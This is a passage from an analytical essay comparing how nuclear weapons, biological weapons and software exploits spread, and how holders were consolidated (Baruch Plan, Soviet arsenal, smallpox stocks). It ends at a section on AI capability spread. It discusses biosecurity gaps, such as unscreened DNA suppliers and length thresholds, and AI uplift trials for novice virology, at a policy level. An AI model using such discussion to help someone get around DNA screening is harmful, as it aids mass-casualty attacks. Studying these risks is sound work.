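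Controlling for past conflict does not help if a worsening dispute causes both the nuclear programme and the fighting. States that sought the bomb but did not get it are a better comparison than states that never sought it, such as Botswana or Costa Rica. But many of the states that gave up did so because an ally offered protection or the threat had passed, so they were probably also safer than the states that continued. Comparing new nuclear states with them could still exaggerate the danger caused by the weapon itself.

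The absence of nuclear war since 1945 sets only a loose limit on the risk from new nuclear states. For the nine states that acquired the bomb after the United States, the first five years with it add up to about 45 years, with no nuclear use. If the years are treated as independent, that record is compatible at the 95% level with any yearly risk up to about 6% per state. Their roughly 410 later years are compatible with any risk up to about 0.7%. The first limit is higher only because there are fewer early years to observe. The United States, the only state to use nuclear weapons in war, did so within a month of its first test, but it was already fighting a world war.

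## Biological weapons and computer exploits: spread through knowledge and copying

Every state that acquired nuclear weapons first had to obtain enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes large plants, which outsiders can watch, restrict or bomb. Biological weapons and computer exploits need no scarce material. Many pathogens occur in nature and multiply by themselves, and an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software) costs nothing to copy. Both might therefore have spread much faster than nuclear weapons.

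### State programmes and the 1972 ban

Governments ran the first large biological weapons programmes. Japan's army killed thousands of prisoners in experiments in occupied Manchuria and spread plague in Chinese cities. Britain, Canada, the United States and the Soviet Union worked on biological weapons during or after the Second World War. By the late 1960s the United States had a stockpile and had tested agents over large areas of the Pacific.

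On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. His advisers thought germs were too slow and unreliable for the battlefield, and nuclear weapons already deterred attacks on the United States. The biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. By his argument, a country that already had better weapons gained by giving up biological ones, because others would then be less likely to copy them.

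The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides no inspectors. Trager explains that some powerful countries considered biological weapons less effective than other weapons they had, so they cared less whether their rivals complied. The later convention on chemical weapons does have inspectors, because governments thought those weapons more useful in battle.

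The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. The programme covered many diseases, including smallpox, whose eradication the Soviet government had proposed. On 2 April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson and his colleagues later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the day of the release.

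The Soviet government already had an established biological weapons programme in 1979, so the Sverdlovsk deaths illustrate the risks of a settled programme rather than those of a transition. The long concealment also shows that any count of countries with biological weapons is unreliable. In 1989 the director of the CIA said that at least ten countries were working on biological weapons. In recent reports, the US State Department concludes that two countries, Russia and North Korea, have offensive programmes, and expresses concern about a few others. The number has probably fallen, but the two figures rest on different standards of evidence, and neither would include a well-hidden programme.

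Trager thinks the ban on biological weapons has helped, even though the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. Scientists cannot admit to working on these weapons, and he notes that Syria is the only state to have recently claimed to possess them. He grants that nobody can be very sure what states would have built without the ban.

### Emigrating specialists, a sect and an insider

When the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow, which began paying such scientists in 1994 to do civilian research. Iranian recruiters approached some of the biologists, and a few accepted, according to 1998 press reports. Others emigrated to the United States, Britain or Israel. There is no public evidence that any state built a large biological arsenal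 with their help.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who studied the former Soviet institutes, explains in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) why hiring a few specialists may achieve little. Much laboratory knowledge is tacit, so people learn it by working beside someone who already has it, and no manual contains it all. In a large programme this knowledge is also divided among many people, so one emigrant takes only a small part of it. Even inside the Soviet Union, moving anthrax production from one plant to another took several years, although the new plant had the documents and experienced staff.

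The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years with little police interference. It began trying to make biological weapons in 1990, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, because the sect used a harmless vaccine strain. It turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Ouagrham-Gormley blames bad management for much of the biological failure. The leader picked people for loyalty, interfered in the work and gave his followers reasons to hide their mistakes. Luck probably mattered too, since the sect was competent enough to make nerve gas.

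The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attack required no spread of knowledge, because the attacker was someone the government had trained and trusted. The United States responded by funding many more laboratories to study dangerous pathogens, which may have improved its defences but also increased the number of insiders.

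No private group has caused mass deaths with a biological weapon, but few are known to have seriously tried. If four groups had tried and all had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 53%, at the 95% confidence level. We therefore cannot tell from this record how much of the safety came from the difficulty of the work and how much from how few people wanted to do it.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

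A laboratory no longer needs a natural sample of every virus it studies, because companies make DNA to order. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American concern to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In the mid-2000s, private firms wrote the first software for checking orders, and the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. One reason for revising that guidance was that laboratories were increasingly buying benchtop machines that make DNA on the spot (Federal Register, 2023).

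The American rules then changed repeatedly. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a 2024 framework that required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened their orders. The first stage was due in April 2025 and a stricter one in October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The new policy came out on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

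NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the US policy on DNA screening in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorised. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

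The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, which do an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("the United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA"; 王, 2026) reports other objections from biosecurity specialists. Kevin Esvelt thinks a determined buyer could get around the length threshold. Gigi Gronvall points out that the rules do not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering DNA. Drew Endy welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that the standards agency in charge will get enough money. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to all suppliers in the American market.

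Suppliers have asked for a law. Jason Gammack, who works for one, calls the voluntary arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, and says a firm that skips the checks may win the order. The heads of several AI companies also asked for a law in June 2026, in an open letter quoted in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists, and top tech leaders want Congress*. They fear that AI will make it easier for people who want biological weapons to get the knowledge they have lacked.

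Screening nucleic acid orders is meant to create a bottleneck like the one uranium provides for nuclear weapons, by controlling a few hundred suppliers instead of millions of people who know some biology. But a buyer needs only one careless supplier. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which publicly show that they screen. Even if 99% of 700 suppliers checked every order perfectly, seven would not. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* adds that about 34% of suppliers are in China, where American rules do not apply. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) are more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, because foreign firms that want American customers may adopt American standards. Incomplete screening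 also has some value, since a buyer who does not know which suppliers are careless risks being reported to the police with each order.

### How much protection hands-on skill gives

Some biologists think tacit knowledge offers less protection than Ouagrham-Gormley's cases suggest. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on attackers' inexperience. The two sides are partly considering different weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley studied governments that wanted large, dependable arsenals, while a lone attacker with a contagious pathogen might need to succeed only once.

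AI has sharpened the disagreement because it can answer a beginner's questions at any hour. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

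Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI companies' safety filters were off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that imitate the steps of making a virus, using a harmless one.

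Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. This is weak evidence that AI gave no help, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6 times.

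Partial progress gives a little more information. At 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills by watching. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many participants with AI had made mistakes before the manual work began. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and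 the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of these 29 (41%) succeeded. Those who planned correctly may also have been better at the manual work, so better advice would not necessarily have raised the others to that rate.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they identified. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect, but there seems to be no published laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models. Machines could also take over some of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still built, stocked and repaired it, and the research does not show that a novice could use it for anything dangerous.

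None of these studies tests Ouagrham-Gormley's claim about organisation. The participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to acquire materials in secret and never had to combine the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues also suggest that experts are better than beginners at spotting wrong answers from AI. If so, the first people to gain a dangerous capability from AI may be trained biologists who lacked one particular skill, a far smaller group than everyone with an internet connection.

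### The exploit leak of 2017

Exploits can spread without anybody learning a skill. On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of hacking tools that researchers attributed to the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Windows to take control of other computers on a network without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft had already released a fix for the flaw.

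| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the fix | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish the tools | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads worldwide | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | 105 |

WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and displayed a ransom demand. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. A British researcher stopped most of its spread on the first day by registering a web address in its code that turned out to work as an off switch.

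English hospitals had received warnings to install the fix, but no one had a formal way of checking whether they had done so. Updates can break other software, so careful organisations test them first, and installing them can mean switching off machines that staff are using. Some scanners and other equipment ran on Windows, and hospitals could not update them without the manufacturer. Many organisations did not have a full list of their computers. A few machines still ran Windows XP, and Microsoft did not make a fix for it generally available until after the attack. An organisation that delayed also suffered only part of the resulting harm, because its infected computers went on to attack others.

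Releasing a fix therefore only starts the repair. If organisations installed it on half of the remaining vulnerable computers every 30 days, about 26% would still be vulnerable after 59 days, when WannaCry struck, and 9% after 105 days, when NotPetya struck. Out of ten million computers, that is 2.6 million and about 900,000. The earlier example of a program with ten flaws leaves out this delay. The attackers needed only four weeks to turn the published tool into WannaCry, and AI that writes exploits could shorten that time.

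NotPetya did more damage, about $10 billion by an American government estimate. It entered companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and permanently destroyed data. It also stole passwords, so one unpatched computer could expose patched ones on the same network.

After EternalBlue leaked, anybody could download it, yet Western governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, the two worst attacks that used it. Both countries deny responsibility. Each already had capable hackers, so the leak may have strengthened existing attackers more than it created new ones. Criminals also used the exploit for years against unpatched computers.

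Copying may have started before the leak. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group linked to China had been using versions of some of the same American tools since 2016, possibly after capturing them in an attack. Whoever uses an exploit sends a copy to the target, who may be able to study and reuse it.

The National Security Agency reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw after learning that somebody had stolen its tools. If it had kept quiet, defenders would have had no fix when the tools leaked. The holder of an exploit can thus start to make it useless to everyone, including itself, by reporting the flaw. But the holder would lose a tool that it may have used for years, so it has a reason to wait, and each month of waiting leaves defenders less time to install a fix before any leak.

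Two destructive outbreaks followed within 75 days of the publication, making this the clearest case of a surge in danger just after a capability spread. But it is only one case, and people remember it because of the damage. When WikiLeaks began to publish documents about the CIA's hacking tools in March 2017, no comparable outbreak followed, though WikiLeaks had held back most of the code.

### Comparison with nuclear weapons

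| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an entrant needs | Large plants, or material from someone who has them | A pathogen, a laboratory and enough skill | A copy, and people who can adapt it |
| What copying adds | Each weapon needs more material | The pathogen multiplies but the skill does not | Perfect copies at almost no cost |
| Visibility | Tests are hard to hide | A programme can stay hidden for decades | Often unknown until someone uses it |
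| Defence after spread | Very limited | Vaccines and treatment, if they exist in time | A fix, once people install it |
| Time until confirmation or formal blame | Under a month (Soviet test, 1949) | 13 years (Sverdlovsk), 7 years (anthrax letters) | 7 to 8 months (WannaCry and NotPetya) |

Jeanloz and Stubbs (2018), in *Governance and Security Through Stability*, attribute part of nuclear diplomacy's success to the years or decades that a nuclear programme takes, which gave governments time to notice it and negotiate. WannaCry came 28 days after the leak of the exploit it used, too soon for governments to negotiate any treaty.

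Jeanloz and Stubbs also argue that threats of retaliation deter less when the victim cannot quickly identify the attacker. In 2017 identification took several months, and the eventual response was mainly sanctions and criminal charges. A government might hesitate to use a contagious disease that could kill its own people, but that risk would not restrain someone who wanted to kill everybody. For such threats, Jeanloz and Stubbs put more weight on limiting the damage, which makes an attack less worthwhile for any attacker. Exploits have so far caused mostly financial harm, but they think that losing water, food and energy across a large region for weeks could kill tens of thousands of people.

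Small laboratories and software are also much harder to target with a preventive attack than reactors are. The Soviet biological programme provoked no such attack during the two decades it secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention. However, the mistaken case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested partly on claims about biological weapons. The United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making them, but American investigators later found none.

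## Moving from many holders to few: the Soviet arsenal, smallpox stocks and plans for international control

Knowledge and copies are hard to take back, but governments have sometimes persuaded holders to surrender weapons, bomb material or stocks of a virus. Such consolidation can make the world safer, but the transition can be dangerous because somebody has to disarm first, and whoever gives up a weapon must rely on the promises of those who keep theirs.

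### Controls first or disarmament first

Several early American plans for controlling the atomic bomb would have reduced the number of nuclear powers from one to none. A group of consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, drafted the most detailed of these, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, for the American government in March 1946. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the drafters did not think inspectors could police nationally owned plants. They therefore wanted a United Nations authority to own all uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any national plant of that kind would then break the rules, whatever its purpose.

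President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to negotiate. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) is the text of the speech in which he presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working, with punishments that no government could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed getting rid of the bombs first and setting up the control system afterwards.

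| Plan | First | Last | Who is exposed if the process stops halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch | Survey of uranium, then inspection and international ownership | The United States disposes of its bombs | The Soviet Union, which has revealed its mines and plants to a country that still has bombs |
| Gromyko | A ban, with all bombs destroyed within three months | States work out a detailed control system | The United States, which has disarmed without a reliable way to detect a secret Soviet programme |

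Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, wrote that Moscow had only "two cards" to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch's plan called for Moscow to give up both at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could have obtained the information and then abandoned the process with little loss to itself.

Plans for international control also carried a risk of attack for the Soviet Union. American planners in the late 1940s had great difficulty choosing targets because they did not know where the Soviet nuclear plants were, and an international survey would have revealed the locations. Zaidi and Dafoe mention a 1949 book in which the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Eliot did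 not speak for the government, but his proposal shows how a plan for peaceful consolidation could become a pretext for preventive attack.

Gromyko defended his own sequence in a February 1947 speech, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records, 106th meeting* (1947). He argued that a ban need not wait for a detailed control system, which would take a long time to design. He complained that the dispute had already wasted eight months, and pointed out that governments had managed to ban poison gas. The comparison was weak because the 1925 gas treaty prohibited only the use of gas. States could keep their stocks for retaliation, so nobody had to disarm first.

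American officials suspected that the Soviet proposal was a way to avoid inspection. Smith (1946), the ambassador in Moscow, called it "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports Gromyko's reply to such criticism that July. He said the Security Council could punish violators, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

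Gromyko's plan might not have exposed the United States at once. The country had nine bombs in 1946, and its scientists would still have known how to build more. The Soviet Union was three years from its first test, so for a while the United States could have rearmed faster than anyone. But many officials wanted the bombs as a counterweight to the much larger Soviet army in Europe. The American head start would also have shrunk each year if the Soviet Union had kept working on a bomb in secret.

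An American draft of December 1945 would have allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete, which might have reduced the risk to both sides. But the United States could have destroyed its bombs a few at a time and built new ones if the Soviet Union cheated, while the Soviet Union could not have taken back the locations of its plants once it had revealed them. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that Moscow would have tolerated any inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington.

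The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also addressed the fear of a breakdown by proposing to spread the new authority's plants among several countries, so that each power would inherit a share if the authority collapsed. This would have kept the Soviet Union from being left with nothing, but it would also have shortened everyone's route to a bomb, in effect making the host countries threshold states. Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years, while one that seized an international plant might need twelve months or less.

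*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, treats the stages of transition as one of three main issues in the talks, along with the form of control and its enforcement. Baruch put most weight on enforcement and insisted on removing the veto. Wallace and the commentator Walter Lippmann thought this missed the point, because other countries would be free to go to war with a violator whatever the Security Council decided.

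In December 1946 the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals, with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the talks continued until November 1949, two months after the world learned of the first Soviet test.

A better sequence would probably not have saved the negotiations. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, so the Soviet position was not completely fixed. But he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that neither Stalin nor Truman would have given the weapon up. It is clear why each side feared the other's sequence, but neither was tried, so we cannot tell from this case how dangerous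 either would have been.

### A race to rearm

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962) that even successful disarmament would not abolish deterrence, because countries that had once made the weapons could make them again. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), he imagined "a nervous world" in which a dozen governments had secret plans to rebuild their arsenals quickly and to attack one another's factories if a crisis came.

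A small head start matters far more in such a world than it does now. If a first bomb takes Baruch's twelve months and a government can then make two a month, a government that starts three months before its rival will have about seven bombs when the rival has one. Six extra bombs would make no difference between two countries with a thousand each, but between two disarmed countries they could destroy the factory where the rival was about to finish its first. Each government would therefore have a reason to start early if it thought the other might.

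Hidden bombs create the same problem even without a race. An inspector who can account for a thousand warheads to within 1% may miss ten. Those ten matter little while everyone else is armed, but they give their owner a monopoly once everyone else has disarmed. Inspections must therefore become more accurate as stocks fall, and the last few weapons are the hardest to give up. Intriligator and Brito's model implies a similar difficulty, because two rivals who disarm together pass back through a range of arsenal sizes at which either could attack without suffering unacceptable retaliation.

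The main reply to Schelling is that disarmament would give governments months rather than minutes to respond to a threat. A president with missiles on alert may have less than half an hour to judge a warning, as in the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, while a government that detects a secret factory has time to check, negotiate or call on other countries. The writer Jonathan Schell proposed in *The Abolition* (1984) that the ability to rebuild could deter cheating. His argument is strongest if each country has many dispersed plants and rebuilding is slow, so that a lead of a few weeks gains little, and weaker if one raid can eliminate a country's ability to rearm. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 give some support to Schelling's worry that factories would become targets. However, Iran's attackers had conventional superiority, and one of them had a large nuclear arsenal, which no country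 would have in Schelling's disarmed world.

### Soviet weapons outside Russia

The break-up of the Soviet Union in December 1991 left long-range nuclear weapons in four countries. Three of them had governments only a few months old.

| Country | Long-range warheads in 1991 (approximate) | Last warheads left for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1,900 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,400 | April 1995 |
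| Belarus | 80 | November 1996 |

Ukraine's share was larger than the British, French and Chinese arsenals combined, but launching the missiles required codes from Moscow, and the units guarding them had belonged to a centralised Soviet command. Under an agreement of December 1991, the Russian president was supposed to get the other three presidents' consent before any launch, but those presidents had no technical means of stopping him.

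This arrangement might not have lasted. Ukraine had physical possession of the weapons and engineers who had designed and built some of the missiles, so with enough time it might have bypassed the controls. Its parliament claimed ownership of the weapons in July 1993. Russia would then have had the same reason to attack that the United States had in Bas and Coe's model, and a deadline for doing so.

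The most portable weapons left first. In autumn 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. In March 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk suspended shipments of these weapons from Ukraine to Russia because he could not be sure that Russia was dismantling the warheads instead of adding them to its own arsenal. He resumed the shipments after Russia agreed to let Ukrainian observers watch the dismantling, and the last of the weapons left Ukraine in May.

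The long-range weapons took longer. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to take on Soviet obligations under an arms reduction treaty and to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Belarus and Kazakhstan moved towards this fairly quickly. Ukraine held out for money, compensation for the uranium in the warheads and promises about its borders. In January 1994 it agreed with Russia and the United States to send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, while Russia sent fuel for Ukrainian power stations containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. If either side had stopped, the other would have lost one instalment, a much smaller risk than Baruch had asked Stalin to accept.

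Theft of nuclear material was in some ways a more immediate danger than war. Soviet security had depended on closed cities, closed borders and reliable wages, all of which failed at about the same time. In 1992 Russian police caught Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear institute near Moscow, who had taken home about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in small amounts that did not show up in the institute's accounts. Police in Prague seized 2.7 kg in December 1994. Neither quantity was enough for a bomb, and no Soviet warhead has been confirmed missing, but other thefts may have gone undetected.

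Congress had begun paying for better security in 1991, in a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The programme paid for safer containers and railway wagons for warheads, repaired the fences around storage sites and helped to destroy missile silos. Kazakhstan's government told American diplomats about a lightly protected stock of nearly 600 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for about twenty bombs, at a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk. In autumn 1994, an American team spent several weeks packing the uranium and flew it to Tennessee. The operation was secret until it was over, because thieves could have learned from an earlier announcement where to find the uranium.

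War was unlikely for several reasons. Moscow kept control of the launch codes throughout, so its relative power changed much less than if it had faced a new nuclear rival. The United States wanted the same outcome as Russia. The three republics needed foreign money and recognition, and Asterisk describes them as trading the weapons for economic and security assistance. Many people in Ukraine and Belarus had also turned against nuclear technology after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Under the strict definition of a holder, the consolidation mostly changed who had custody of the weapons. Its main achievement was to prevent three states from becoming holders later.

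### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 5 December 1994, after Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. The memorandum gave "assurances" and did not commit anyone to fight for Ukraine. Russia, the most likely attacker, could also veto Security Council action.

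In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. In February 2022 it invaded the rest of the country and began the largest war in Europe since 1945. Both attacks broke the Budapest promises. They also fit the commitment problem closely, since Ukraine had made a concession it could not take back in exchange for restraint that Russia could abandon at any time.

Whether consolidation contributed to the war depends on what Ukraine could otherwise have kept. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine needed a nuclear deterrent because Russia might one day try to reconquer it. His warning about Russia looks much better today than it did to his critics then. But Ukraine would have had to gain control of the weapons, replace ageing parts without a warhead industry and pay for this during an economic collapse. Its missiles had been designed for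 targets on another continent and were poorly suited to use against a neighbour. The United States and Russia would both have tried to stop Ukraine from keeping the arsenal, and an attempt to do so might have led Russia to attack in the 1990s instead.

A working Ukrainian deterrent would probably have made the invasion of 2022 less likely. It would also have made Ukraine and Russia hostile nuclear neighbours for as long as both kept the weapons, with the risks of accident and escalation that India and Pakistan have faced. The yearly danger during the transition itself was low by any measure. The broken assurances count toward the accumulated danger of the settlement that followed, but only in proportion to the chance that Ukraine could have built a usable deterrent without being attacked first, which nobody can estimate well.

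The breach also makes later negotiations harder, because a government considering giving up a weapon has now seen a nuclear power break a written promise to a state that did so. In 2023 Russia said it had moved nuclear weapons back into Belarus. Moscow keeps control of them, so the number of holders has not changed, but the number of places that need guarding has increased again.

### Smallpox stocks

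The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in October 1977. After that, laboratories were the only known sources of the virus, and the World Health Organization (WHO) asked governments to destroy their stocks or send them to a few approved centres. About 75 laboratories had reported holding the virus in the mid-1970s. In 1981 four countries still had it, and by 1984 the only official stocks were in Atlanta and Moscow. The Russian stock later moved to a laboratory in Siberia.

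A laboratory that gave up its smallpox virus did not become vulnerable to a rival, so the order in which laboratories gave it up mattered little. Hidden and forgotten stocks were a greater problem. In 2014 a scientist clearing a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found sealed vials of smallpox dating from the 1950s, and tests showed the virus in two of them could still grow. Nobody had lied about these vials, but the Soviet Union hid a weapons programme that worked on smallpox while the country kept one of the two official stocks. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of that programme, later said it had produced smallpox by the ton.

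The eradication of smallpox made the remaining stocks of the virus more dangerous. Countries stopped routine vaccination, so most people under 45 have no protection. A vial that could have caused a small outbreak in 1970 could now start an epidemic, much as a hidden bomb gains value when everyone else disarms. Governments have kept large stocks of vaccine as a defence, and the World Health Assembly has repeatedly postponed the destruction of the last two official stocks of the virus. Those who want to keep them say researchers need live virus. Destroying them would also achieve less than it once would have, because scientists have published the virus's genetic sequence, and in 2017 a Canadian team made the related horsepox virus from purchased DNA.

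### The death in Birmingham

Janet Parker, a medical photographer, worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. She fell ill on 11 August 1978 and died a month later, the last person known to have died of smallpox. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered. Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, killed himself while in quarantine. WHO had refused to make the laboratory an approved centre, and smallpox work there was due to finish at the end of the year.

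The microbiologist Reginald Shooter led the official inquiry, which reported in 1980. It concluded that Parker had caught a strain the laboratory was handling in late July. The laboratory lacked facilities that WHO required, some of its staff had no special training, and Parker's last vaccination was too old to protect her. British safety advisers had nevertheless allowed the work to continue. Shooter also found that Bedson had told WHO the amount of smallpox work was falling, when it had risen substantially as he tried to finish his research before the closure.

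This is the evidence that the deadline contributed to the accident. If the work had doubled and the risk of an escape rose in proportion, the deadline would account for half of that year's risk. The planned closure also gave the university little reason to pay for better containment that it would need for only a few months. But the deadline cannot explain why the laboratory was inadequate to begin with. Another photographer at the same medical school had caught a milder form of smallpox in 1966, long before anyone planned to close the laboratory.

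It is still uncertain how the virus reached Parker. Shooter thought it had most likely travelled through a service duct to a room where she made telephone calls, though he also considered contact with a person or contaminated equipment. When the authorities prosecuted the university for safety failings, its lawyers attacked the duct theory and won an acquittal. Smallpox can travel between floors, as a 1970 outbreak in a German hospital had suggested, but the patient there was coughing out far more virus than a laboratory normally releases. If Parker caught the virus another way, the extra experiments may have mattered less, or not at all.

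In 1973, before the consolidation, a laboratory assistant in London caught smallpox, and two people who visited the next bed in her hospital ward died. As a rough comparison, England had two known laboratory outbreaks in the decade before WHO began reducing the number of laboratories, and one in the eight years or so that the reduction took. The later rate was no higher overall. It was probably higher per laboratory, because so many had closed, but a single accident cannot establish that. There have been no known infections from smallpox laboratories since 1978, and Parker's death helped to persuade other institutions to give up their stocks, so the consolidation has very probably prevented more deaths than it caused.

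### When giving up a weapon is easier

South Africa avoided the dispute over sequence by disarming in secret. It dismantled its six bombs, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and told the world about them only in 1993. Its enemies could not take advantage of the disarmament because they did not know about it. The secrecy also meant that inspectors could not watch the dismantling and had to work out from old records how much uranium the country had made. South Africa could accept this order because the threats that had led it to build the bombs, including Cuban troops in Angola, were receding, whereas the threats Stalin faced in 1946 were growing.

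It also helps if the weapons go to a state that already has many. Russia's arsenal was so large that a few thousand more warheads, most of them due for dismantling, gave it little new power over anyone except the countries that surrendered them. Transferring a technology to a new central holder is harder, because everyone else must then worry about who controls that holder. Soviet officials assumed that the international authority Baruch proposed would in practice be American. Proposals for a single international AI project would have to answer the same objection.

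Money and practical help can shorten the period of weak custody, but pressure to finish quickly can create a new danger, as it may have done in Birmingham. A safer schedule would stop the riskiest work well before closure and fund full protection until the last vial or warhead was gone. This would be most expensive near the end, when the work seems least worth funding.

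## How fast dangerous AI capabilities spread from the first developers

Researchers can time the spread of an AI capability more precisely than the spread of a weapon, because they can give every new model the same test. Most measurements so far concern hacking, and many come from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

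The way developers release a model strongly affects how many people can misuse its capabilities. The owner of a *closed* model keeps its trained parameters, or weights, private and lets customers send it requests. The owner can block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, run it privately and remove its safeguards.

### From one developer to several

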